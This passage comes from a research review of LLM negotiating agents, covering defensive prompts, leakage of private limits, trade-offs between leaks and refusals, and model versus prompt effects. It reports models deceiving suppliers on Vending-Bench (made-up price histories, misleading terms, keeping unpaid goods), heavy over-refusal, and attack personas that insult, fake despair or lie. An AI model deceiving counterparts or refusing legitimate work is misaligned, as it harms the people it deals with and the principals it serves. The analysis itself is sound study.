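Rani tested this kind of inference on 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Programs that had learned from earlier negotiations guessed the budget to within $300, or 5% of that range, about 82% to 83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would be that accurate about 10% of the time.

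Adding random noise to the offers cut the programs' success to between 33% and 40%. It also cut the closing rate from 97.0% to 90.4%, so hiding the limit lost deals here too, although the loss was much smaller than the one Liu measured for the scaffold. The agents in these simulations followed a formula and were not language models. The formula moved them all the way to their limit by the last round, which made the limit easier to guess than a more careful negotiator's would be.

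The scaffold doesn't address the risk that a counterpart will infer the limit from offers that approach it, even if they never cross it. One of the scaffold's examples is to counter at $2,500 with a ceiling of $2,600, which gives the counterpart a fairly good idea of the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues already measure this kind of inference as a skill, scoring agents on how accurately they estimate a counterpart's limit from its prices and messages.

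Tapered concessions can hide the limit better. For the seller who tapered down to $14,000, the same arithmetic gives a floor of $13,950 instead of the real $12,000. The agent doesn't have to refuse anything, but it may lose a buyer who believes the false floor and can't pay that much.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Li and Shi argue that the trade-off is structural, meaning that it limits the other methods they tried as well as their own prompt. They plot each model version by how often it leaks and how often it refuses, and draw a line along the best results. No version has low rates of both. But a line drawn this way never has results beyond it, so the plot shows only that none of these versions kept both rates low.

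Li and Shi also tried five ways to escape the trade-off between leaks and refusals, but none worked. The attempts, all on small open-weight models, included repeating the training, using reinforcement learning, combining rewards and adding data. None tested a different prompt. Even in the training runs, leaks and refusals didn't always trade off. Between the second and third rounds, a Llama model went from 9 leaks to 7 and from 20 refusals to 15, out of 108 conversations. Li and Shi cite a similar trade-off in Anthropic's training of Claude Opus as outside support.

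The judging is also not reliable enough to support the claim. Li and Shi report that three judge models agreed perfectly on 60 conversations, but they chose those 60 because the right verdict was clear. On one small model they had trained, two judges agreed barely more often than chance. One judge's verdicts showed that the training had significantly reduced harm (p = 0.011), but the other's did not (p = 0.75). The main judge, GPT-5-mini, was also one of the models tested and one of the heaviest refusers. The evidence for a difference between models is stronger. On 24 cases that Li and Shi wrote later, the low-harm models they could test had harm rates of 24% or less, while the heavy refusers had rates of 76% or more.

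Evidence from outside price negotiation is mixed. *GapLeak* (2026) tested two defensive instructions on agents that carry out tasks on the web. The instructions raised a privacy score from 10% to 21% and 23%, but task success fell from 53% to 38% and 30%. In *Facts Without Rules*, privacy measures had no measurable effect on task success. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), which tested personal agents in a simulated social network, also found no loss of task quality. But its privacy instructions increased leakage in some settings, partly because agents adopted the vague wording the instructions recommended and the judge counted it as partial disclosure.

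Liu's careful rule-based agent never leaked a secret, yet it closed 82% of its negotiations, which shows that the task itself doesn't force a choice between protecting secrets and closing deals. The agent had some inside knowledge of how the benchmark names its documents, and it is a fixed program rather than a language model. But its result suggests that the difficulty comes from the models and their instructions.

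Bergemann and colleagues found a related tension between getting good prices and closing deals when they trained small models. Imitating examples of bargaining roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals, and a second stage of training partly reversed both effects. Yet among five leading models they compared, the one with the highest surplus share also had the highest closing rate. It opened far from its limit, then conceded enough to reach agreement.

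*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the structural claim most directly. Its agents had to reply usefully to a counterpart, in bargaining and other disputes, without revealing private facts. An opponent model that saw only the conversation wrote down what it could infer about the principal. A judge model then compared those notes with the truth, counting serious leaks up to three times as heavily as minor ones. A separate score measured how far the reply advanced the principal's task.

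When Huang and colleagues reproduced the PrincipalBench scaffold on Qwen3-4B, the trade was again a bad one, with leakage falling from 58% to 51% and usefulness from 52% to 36%. A different prompt, which has the model reason about loyalty before it replies, slightly improved both scores on the same model. On Llama-3.1-8B, that prompt cut leakage from 37% to 19% and raised usefulness from 58% to 62%. It did almost nothing for another small model, Marin-8B, and didn't reduce leakage for Claude Opus 4.8. So a loyalty prompt can reduce leakage without reducing usefulness, but whether it does depends on the model.

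Training against an opponent model worked better than either prompt. It cut Qwen3-4B's leakage to 19% and raised its usefulness to 60%. On PrincipalBench, the trained model's refusals fell from 42% to 11% and its leaks from 12.0% to 10.2%. The drop in leaks is only about two conversations out of 108, but leaks would have risen if fewer refusals always meant more leaks.

In the leaks that Huang and colleagues still found after training, the agent typically handled a legitimate request properly and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. An agent that leaves out the extra fact protects its principal without refusing anything, which may be why both scores could improve together. But the scores cover only single replies, so they don't measure whether the trained agents would also close more deals.

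## The case that the model matters more than the prompt

Huang and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B more by training it than by prompting it, and the prompt that helped Llama-3.1-8B did almost nothing for Marin-8B. The third view of defensive prompts, which generalizes from results like these, is that a model's capability and training decide how well it bargains and that instructions about style add little. A principal who believes this will choose the model carefully and spend little time on the prompt's wording.

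### Four copies of one market

Much of the support for this view comes from Project Deal. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic built each agent's system prompt from the answers.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market was real, the all-Opus one that produced the 186 deals. Participants didn't learn which it was until they had filled in a survey.

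The same goods were for sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare what different models got for the same item. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby and, with several buyers interested, got $65. The same buyer paid $65 for a folding bicycle in one market and $38 in another, where a Haiku agent was selling it.

Comparing sales of the same item across markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers (p = 0.030) and that Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (p = 0.015). These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each (p = 0.001). Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the pairings of buyers and sellers, and it notes that the price effects may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding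 promising deals. Most principals would consider finding those deals part of the model's skill.

The people with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A principal's satisfaction with an agent is therefore little evidence that the model is good or that the prompt works.

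### Aggressive instructions and asking prices

Some participants wanted a gentle agent, including one who hoped coworkers would see someone "nice and not a haggler". Others wanted an agent that bargained hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and classify each participant's instructions as aggressive or not.

At first sight, aggression paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. But those sellers had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, by about $26 on average, and a higher asking price can raise the final price however the agent behaves. Suppose a friendly seller lists a lamp at $20, would accept $10, and gets $16. An aggressive seller lists another lamp at $30, would also accept $10, and gets $22. The second lamp sold for $6 more, yet both agents captured the same fraction of the range between the minimum and the asking price:

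(16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = (22 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.6

Anthropic used this fraction to separate the agent's bargaining from the price its principal had asked for. Measured this way, the aggressive sellers' advantage shrank to the equivalent of $0.95, which isn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which isn't significant either.

A non-significant effect can still be large if the measurement is imprecise. Anthropic's post gives p-values rather than confidence intervals, but we can estimate rough intervals from them. For aggressive buyers, p = 0.778 puts the estimated $0.56 effect 0.28 standard errors from zero. One standard error is therefore about $2 (0.56/0.28), and the 95% interval extends about $4 on either side of the estimate. The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates.

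| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 points (−8 to 18) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to $2.70) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to $4.50) |

The intervals for the effect of instructions are wide enough to include effects as large as the model's. An aggressive prompt could have saved buyers $3 per purchase, more than Opus did, without producing a significant result in Project Deal. If the two sets of estimates are treated as independent, the difference between the model effect and the instruction effect isn't significant for buyers or sellers. Anthropic writes that model quality "mattered much more" than instructions. Its data show that Opus bargained better than Haiku but are too imprecise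 to show that instructions matter less.

The imprecision comes from the design. Many participants had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, so the study could compare the two models for the same person. But each participant's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so the study could only compare instructions across different people selling different things.

That is also why the asking prices are hard to interpret. Participants who asked for $26 more may have owned better things, in which case Anthropic's adjustment is right. Or they may have asked more for similar things, in which case they earned money by opening high, and the adjustment removes an effect that a hard-bargainer persona is supposed to produce. Randomly assigning the instructions would have distinguished between these explanations.

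People's instructions did affect how the agents behaved. The agent looking for a bicycle was told to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and throughout the negotiation it described itself wiping away tears and taking off its hat. But an agent can talk in character without holding out for a price, which is harder.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their taste in reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. Again, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

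This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because Anthropic itself changed the instructions. The result can't be due to the kind of person who asks for an aggressive agent or the kind of goods that person owns.

The agents traded well, and most of the market's shortfall came from how little they knew about their principals. Participants had ranked ten books by interest, and after a five-minute chat an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A principal writing a prompt of a few hundred words therefore has reason to use them to describe what they want instead of how tough the agent should be. In less friendly settings, this also adds risk, because the agent can leak any private fact in the prompt.

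### Knowing what the other side wants

If the model matters more, it is probably because bargaining takes skills an instruction can't supply. In the clearest demonstration, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce gave agents the information a negotiator would most like to have.

The agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, down payment, warranty and color. Each agent had private weights for these terms. In some conditions, the prompt also told one or both agents which terms were critical, important or flexible for the other side. A skilled seller who learns that the buyer badly wants fast delivery would offer it in exchange for a higher price.

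The agents understood the lists, and their private reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. But in 100 negotiations per condition, when only the seller had a list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one. Sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer. When both sides had lists, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, where each side scores 0 at its walk-away point and 1 for its ideal contract.

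Cosentino and colleagues computed two numbers for each new offer to see what went wrong. The first adds up how far the offer moved toward what the agent believed the other side wanted. The second averages how far it moved in the agent's own favor on its top priorities. Suppose every term runs from 0 to 1 and the seller cares most about the price and the down payment. If the seller speeds up delivery by 0.3 and asks for nothing in return, its offer scores 0.3 on the first number and 0 on the second. If the seller also raises the price by 0.1, the second number becomes (0.1 + 0) / 2, or 0.05. A good negotiator's offers should score above zero on both, but the agents regularly made concessions without gaining anything on their own top priorities.

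That could still be a habit of accommodating people, which an instruction might correct, so Cosentino and colleagues added one. Before each offer, the agent had to write down a term it would concede, a term it would demand in return, and the whole trade. Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient, meaning no closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents could state individual trades but couldn't combine them into a plan.

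This is good evidence that a template doesn't create a strategy, but it doesn't show whether a template would protect a principal. Both agents in a negotiation used the template, so neither could gain an advantage by being the only one to have it. Neither agent faced a manipulative counterpart. Following a secrecy instruction also takes much less planning than negotiating a ten-term trade.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in AgoraBench

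Oh and colleagues compared buyers directly in AgoraBench, the benchmark they introduced in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. AgoraBench has nine simulated markets, with complications such as a monopoly seller, payment in installments or a seller with a bad reputation. In all but one market, either side may misrepresent things like the product's quality.

One experiment varied the opening price in a negotiation over a camera. The numbers below are the average final prices for three buyer models, all several generations old.

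| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

Lowering the seller's opening price by $30 saved the buyers $5 to $15. Replacing Flash with 1.5 Pro saved $37 to $63. Making the first offer helped the two Pro models but not Flash, which paid more than in either of the other conditions. Whether to instruct a buyer to bid first would therefore have depended on the model.

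Smaller models also made mistakes that no one writing a sensible prompt would ask for. In one negotiation, a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $480, lowered its bid to $475 and then $450, before going back up to $480 and closing the deal.

But a larger model didn't always bargain better. Oh and colleagues score buyers with MERIT, the sum of three parts worth about 1 point each: the buyer's share of the bargaining zone, how far the price fell from the seller's opening offer, and how closely the product matched what the buyer wanted. They fitted the weights to the judgments of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. Averaged over the nine markets, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.38 and Flash 1.04, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly tied at 1.25 and 1.24.

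Oh and colleagues then tried to improve the buyers with in-context learning, which puts feedback based on MERIT into the prompt, and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights using the human judgments. Both methods improved the buyers' bargaining and raised deal rates for several models. So AgoraBench doesn't support the strongest version of the third view, that only training matters. But the successful prompt gave the model feedback on how well a strategy worked, which is much more information than an order to be tough.

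The improvement may also come from buying the right thing more often rather than from better protection, since a buyer that pays its entire limit for exactly the right camera still earns at least 1.10 points out of 3 for the match. More direct evidence on protection comes from Huang and colleagues, whose training reduced leaks, and from Liu and colleagues, whose trained buyer held up against hostile sellers.

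### Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8

Training can also make a model easier to exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business and deals with suppliers. According to a post reproduced on Backlist, Anthropic explains the decline in the Opus 4.8 system card, which describes the model and its tests, and the model's failings included weak robustness against adversarial agents.

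Commentators connect this to Anthropic's effort to avoid dishonesty. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, found that the new model was considerably more honest than Opus 4.7 but performed worse in adversarial situations. According to the review, Anthropic had probably removed training for such situations to avoid dishonesty. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the removed training as business training and argues that a model needs to learn to handle adversarial games.

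A model that practices against lying suppliers gets better prices by spotting their lies, but also by inventing a rival quote. Unless the training penalizes invented quotes, the model can learn to do both. Removing that training would then remove the model's own lying along with its wariness.

Later models behaved as this account would predict. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A principal who chooses a model for its earnings may get this behavior too.

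But lying wasn't enough to make a model good at business. Starting with $500, GPT-6 Sol finished the simulated year with an average of $14,428. Opus 5.5 finished with an average of $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. A newer version of a model isn't necessarily a better negotiator, so a principal who relies on the model for protection has to check again after each upgrade.

The episode supports the view that training matters, with some reservations. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ in other ways, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of one change in training. A distrust instruction might also make up for some of the loss if Opus 4.8 can recognize a dishonest supplier but no longer tends to look for one. The loyalty prompt tested by Huang and colleagues didn't reduce leakage for this model, which is discouraging. But that test measured how well the model kept secrets, and a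 prompt could make a model harder to fool without reducing how much it leaks.

### Few people were trying to cheat

Project Deal tested whether tone changes prices among colleagues who were selling spare belongings and spending $100 from Anthropic. They had little reason to lie about items such as a plush dog, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. "Negotiate hard" is also a different instruction from "don't believe claims you can't verify", so a null result for the first is little evidence about the second.

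Telling an agent to be distrustful can help only when someone tries to deceive it. Suppose a false claim costs a buyer $6 when it works, and the instruction stops half of such claims. If one counterpart in ten lies, the instruction saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $6, or $0.30 per deal. Project Deal's estimate for aggressive buyers had a standard error of about $2, so an experiment of that size would almost certainly not detect a benefit this small. If every counterpart lies, the same instruction saves $3 per deal, more than the difference between Opus and Haiku. If no counterpart lies, it saves nothing, and its only measurable effect is the harm done by making the agent suspicious of honest people.

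Anthropic's employees behaved differently when they had a shop to exploit. The company's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how they goaded a Claude shopkeeper in the office lunchroom into selling them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Comparing defensive prompts in that shop would have been far more informative than comparing them among people swapping household items.

A benchmark can also allow deception without putting buyers under much pressure. In AgoraBench, four of the five buyer models scored higher in the single-product market that allowed deception than in the plain one. This doesn't show that deception is harmless, because the products differed between the markets and the buyers could lie too.

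There is also evidence that style can matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall. Aggressive ones sometimes got strong terms but more often ended without a deal. Anthropic notes a tension between its null result and Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

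Whether the model or the prompt matters more depends heavily on which models and which prompts are compared. Project Deal set Anthropic's best model against its smallest, a wide gap, and compared prompts that differed mainly in attitude. A comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in AgoraBench would have suggested that the model hardly matters. A prompt that reliably kept a negotiator's limit secret could help more than a better model against a counterpart that fully exploits a leaked limit, like the script in Liu's benchmark.

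How much a prompt helps also depends on the model. Microsoft's defensive prompt, for example, helped GPT-5.4 much more than GPT-4.1. If stronger models follow such instructions better, a principal who pays for one has more reason to write a careful prompt.

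## Does a hard-bargainer persona change the price?

A hard-bargainer persona lets the model decide which prices to offer or accept. In some studies, agents with such personas get much better prices, but in others they almost never close a deal.

The studies also test different uses of a persona. Some test it as an attack, where one agent uses it to get more out of an ordinary counterpart. Others compare personas as bargaining styles. A test of defense would measure whether the persona protects an agent from a counterpart that tries to manipulate it. Some of the experiments below include counterparts that lie or beg, but they weren't designed to measure how well a tough persona resists them, so the results are direct evidence about prices and lost deals but only indirect evidence about protection.

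### Tone, offers and acceptance

A persona can change the tone of an agent's messages, the prices it offers and the rounds in which it offers them, and which of the counterpart's offers it accepts.

Designers of automated negotiators often describe the schedule with a curve that Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, credit to Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998):

offer(t) = start + (limit − start) × (t/T)^(1/b)

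Here t is the current round, T is the last round, and b controls how early the agent concedes. At b = 1 the agent concedes the same amount every round. At b = 0.2 the exponent is 5, so halfway to the deadline the agent has moved 0.5^5, or 3%, of the way to its limit. At b = 2 the exponent is 0.5, and the agent has moved 71% of the way by the same point. The table applies the formula to the car seller who opens at $15,000 and has a limit of $12,000.

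| Time used | b = 0.2 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $14,997 | $14,250 | $13,500 |
| 50% | $14,906 | $13,500 | $12,879 |
| 75% | $14,288 | $12,750 | $12,402 |
| 90% | $13,229 | $12,300 | $12,154 |

A hard-bargainer persona is supposed to produce something like the b = 0.2 column, but that strategy can lose deals that both sides could accept. If the buyer's limit is $14,500 in a ten-round negotiation, the b = 0.2 seller doesn't offer a price within that limit until round seven. A buyer who gives up in round six never hears such an offer, even though the buyer's limit is $2,500 above the seller's.

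A tough persona can change which offers a model accepts even if it doesn't change the model's own schedule of offers. A sensible rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the one the agent was about to make. A seller who plans to ask for $13,500 next should take $13,600. A model playing a stubborn character may refuse it anyway, because stubborn people don't give in.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a seller that held out too long. Its prompt described it as aggressive and patient, and its minimum price was $1,000. The buyer, whose maximum was $1,100, offered $1,050. The seller rejected this and asked for $1,200, and the buyer ended the conversation.

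### How models concede without a persona

Shah and colleagues measured how four small OpenAI models bargain when nobody tells them to be tough. Each model negotiated the price of a house against a copy of itself 100 times. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People who had done the same task settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint.

The median sale price was $225,000 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which left the seller with no gain. It was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Sellers on three of the four models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early in the negotiation, although their instructions forbade it.

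Shah and colleagues also compared the shape of the concessions. People tended to hold firm, concede in a burst, and hold firm again. The curve above can't describe that pattern, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped one and calculated how much of the negotiation fell outside the burst. The figure was 64% for human buyers and under 1% for GPT-4.1-mini buyers, because the model conceded steadily from start to finish.

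But a rigid pattern didn't guarantee a good price. GPT-4o-mini sellers spent 74% of the negotiation outside the burst, slightly more than human sellers, and still ended up at their limit. How much an agent concedes in total matters at least as much as when it concedes.

In other runs, Shah and colleagues varied which side had better alternatives and more time, but the models mostly failed to use the advantage. When GPT-4.1-nano buyers had the stronger position and full details of the house, they paid a median of $235,000, the most they were allowed to pay. So telling a model that it is in a strong position may not make it bargain like someone who is. These are all small models, and larger ones may respond better.

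### What patience is worth

Conceding late helps an agent only if it can wait longer than its counterpart. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein calculated how much that ability is worth. In his model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and every round of delay makes the sum worth less to them. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. A more patient person has a factor closer to 1.

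Whoever proposes first should offer just enough that the other person has no reason to wait. Let x be the first proposer's share, and let y be the share the responder would get by rejecting the offer and proposing next. The responder's y arrives one round later, so it is worth only d2 × y today, where d2 is the responder's discount factor. The first proposer therefore offers exactly that much:

1 − x = d2 × y

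If the responder did get to propose, the same reasoning would apply in reverse, so 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 d2)

When both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.53 of the bargaining zone and the responder gets 0.47. If the responder's factor rises to 0.95, the responder gets 0.66. In a $2,500 bargaining zone, that small increase in patience is worth about $450 to the responder.

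In Rubinstein's model, the two bargainers agree in the first round because each already knows the other's limit and patience, so the patient one doesn't have to hold out. Real negotiators don't know these things, so an agent has to show its patience by refusing offers, and it may lose the deal by doing so. Tone could help if it convinced the counterpart that the agent was willing to wait.

Deng and colleagues tested whether a prompt can make a model more or less patient. They ran both sides on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model from 2023, and told each agent the other's limit. The prompt described both agents as patient in one condition, and as busy and wanting to close quickly in the other, "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price".

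The seller always made the first offer, and captured about 0.63 of the zone when both agents were patient and 0.78 when both were busy. If both agents have the same discount factor d, Rubinstein's formula gives the first mover a share of 1/(1 + d), so these shares correspond to discount factors of 0.59 and 0.28.

A sentence about patience can therefore change the price. But this test of style changed both sides together, so it doesn't show that a principal gains by making only their own agent patient. The seller did worse when both were patient. If the formula held, a patient buyer facing a busy seller would get 0.51 of the zone, compared with 0.22 for a busy buyer, but Deng and colleagues didn't run that negotiation.

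The busy prompt also told the agents they could accept less, which directly affects acceptance. The models lost nothing by waiting. The discount factors are a convenient way to describe the prices, but the models may not have arrived at those prices by discounting the future.

### Insulting, begging and competitive agents

The best-known early persona experiment tested personas as a means of attack. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced a test platform called NegotiationArena and used it to have two copies of GPT-4 negotiate with each other. One copy had no persona. The other was told either to be "cunning" and to humiliate and insult its opponent, or to be "desperate" and to fake despair and beg. They ran each pairing 80 times in each of three types of game.

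Begging improved payoffs by about 20% against ordinary GPT-4, but insults were riskier. In one game, an ordinary agent started with $100 and had to agree with a second agent on how to split it, or both would get nothing. Without a persona, the second agent almost never got more than half. With a cunning, insulting persona, it got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the persona.

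Both numbers can be right because Bianchi and colleagues counted a failed negotiation as a tie and left ties out of the win rate. An agent that gets $65 in three games out of four and nothing in the fourth, where negotiation fails, has a 100% win rate but averages only about $49 per game.

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) compares seven persona styles, including a control with no assigned personality, in a similar buying and selling game. The experiment had 1,737 rounds and used six models. The seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60, in an invented currency. The table converts the average prices into surplus shares.

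| Persona | Price as seller | Seller's share | Price as buyer | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 0.80 | 46.38 | 0.68 |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 0.75 | 47.04 | 0.65 |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 0.58 | 49.04 | 0.55 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 0.38 | 46.74 | 0.66 |
| None | 47.54 | 0.38 | 50.99 | 0.45 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 0.19 | 52.39 | 0.38 |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 0.18 | 52.33 | 0.38 |

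A competitive persona more than doubled the seller's share and raised the buyer's by half, which is the strongest evidence that a persona can change the price. Begging helped buyers but had no effect for sellers.

The choice of persona also affected prices about as much as the choice of model. Sellers' average prices ranged from 43.63 to 55.96 across personas and from 40.07 to 55.05 across models. Buyers' average prices varied by about 6 across personas and by about 6 across models. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the model matters more than the prompt, and with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices. But the personas were more extreme than most of what Anthropic's employees asked for in that project, and Jeon and colleagues assigned them instead of letting participants choose.

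Part of the gain may come from the persona's added emphasis on price rather than from its character. In the sample negotiation that Jeon and colleagues print, the buyer's basic goal was to buy the item and pay at most 60. Its competitive persona included a further instruction to spend as little as possible.

The study is also unclear about lost deals. Jeon and colleagues describe a draw as a negotiation that ends without agreement, but they give the 96 draws an average sale price of exactly 50. Either these were sales at the midpoint, or the averages count failed negotiations as sales at that price. Draws made up only 5.5% of rounds, too few to explain the large differences in price. Because their meaning is unclear, we can't use them to tell how many deals each persona lost.

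In a simulated refund dispute, *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) measured how much agents reduced their original demand. Agents with highly agreeable personas had given up over 40% of it by the final turns, while disagreeable agents stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. The offers themselves differed, but this doesn't show whether the disagreeable agents ended up with more money.

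Advice based on human personalities may not transfer to prompts. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared models with people in simulated disputes between buyers and sellers. Agreeable personas lowered every model's score, but people's scores were not significantly associated with any measured personality trait. A prompted model seems to act out its personality more consistently than a person does, which makes the persona a stronger and riskier tool than human experience would suggest.

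### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

The largest comparison of negotiating styles comes from a competition whose results MIT Sloan summarized as showing the power of warmth. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) collected 451 agents from 278 participants and ran 180,098 negotiations among them. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a rental contract and a job offer.

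Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and on dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). The two scores were separate, so a prompt could be high on both. The researchers then estimated how each score was related to the results.

In the chair sale, dominant agents captured more value on average, even with failed negotiations included, because they got better terms. Warm agents also did, because they reached more deals, but in the rental and job negotiations they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents.

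These effects were modest, judging by an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations. In price negotiations, its fitted equation predicts a 55% chance of a deal for the coldest possible prompt and 73% for the warmest. But the warmth and dominance scores together explained only 0.2% of the variation in how much value an agent captured, and neither had a statistically significant effect on it. The effect of dominance became significant only in the larger analysis.

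Participants also chose their own prompts, so other differences could explain part of the pattern. For example, someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a clearer one. The coldest prompts also involved more than conceding slowly. One, called "The Art of the Deal", included instructions to lie about deadlines, make threats and attack the opponent personally. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. Those walkaways are good evidence against insulting people, but weak evidence against opening high and conceding slowly.

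The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" told it to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It scored high on both warmth (95) and dominance (85), and it did well both at reaching deals and at capturing value. This suggests that a principal should have the agent make tough offers without using tough language.

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation more than persona. Its prompt made the agent work out an acceptable price range and a walk-away point before negotiating, and included safeguards to keep this plan hidden from the counterpart. These instructions directly address making and accepting offers, which a persona leaves unspecified. The agent closed 81% of its negotiations and captured more value than 93% of its competitors.

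A cold style may hurt a negotiator less when the counterpart has poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, the MIT professor who led the research, told MIT Sloan that a side with very poor alternatives may stay in the negotiation even if the other side is disrespectful. A large company bargaining with a small supplier can therefore be disrespectful with less risk of losing the deal than the supplier can.

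### Agents that negotiate but don't accept

Some personas lead to so few deals that there are hardly any prices to compare. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) also tested style. They gave the buyer and seller the same personality and ran 100 negotiations over consumer products for each model and condition.

Keluskar and colleagues' disagreeable prompt describes the agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Because this wording is so hostile, they also wrote a neutral version that calls the agent direct, candid, independent-minded, "skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

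| Persona on both sides | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 71% | 26% | 60% |
| None | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| Disagreeable, neutral wording | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Disagreeable, hostile wording | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The disagreeable persona almost stopped GPT-4o agents from accepting offers, but they kept making new ones. They accepted an offer in only 1% of negotiations and moved away from their opening offer in 90%, close to the 95% for agents without a persona.

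Keluskar and colleagues compared the disagreeable persona with an explicit order to keep proposing and never accept. Under that order, GPT-4o revised its opening offer in only 63% of negotiations, so the persona did not simply have the same effect as an order to refuse. Other models behaved differently. The persona cut DeepSeek's revision rate from 88% to 47%, so it affected the offers as well as the acceptance. The logs record only whether an agent revised its offer, so a one-dollar concession counts the same as a hundred-dollar one.

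With the hostile version, GPT-4o's deals would have to be worth 37 times as much to break even, which no improvement in price could achieve. The neutral version is more worrying for a principal, because a reasonable person might write something like it. It cut the number of deals by more than half for all three models, and GPT-4o's deals would have to be worth 2.3 times as much to break even.

Emotions have similar effects. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned one of six emotional states, including neutral, to each side and had five models bargain over 350 real products. This also tested style. Angry buyers closed 0.39% of negotiations, neutral buyers 15.33% and happy buyers 28.91%. The rates are low partly because half of the runs had no acceptable deal, since the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost. Even if every deal happened in the other half, angry buyers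 closed fewer than 1% of the negotiations where a deal was possible.

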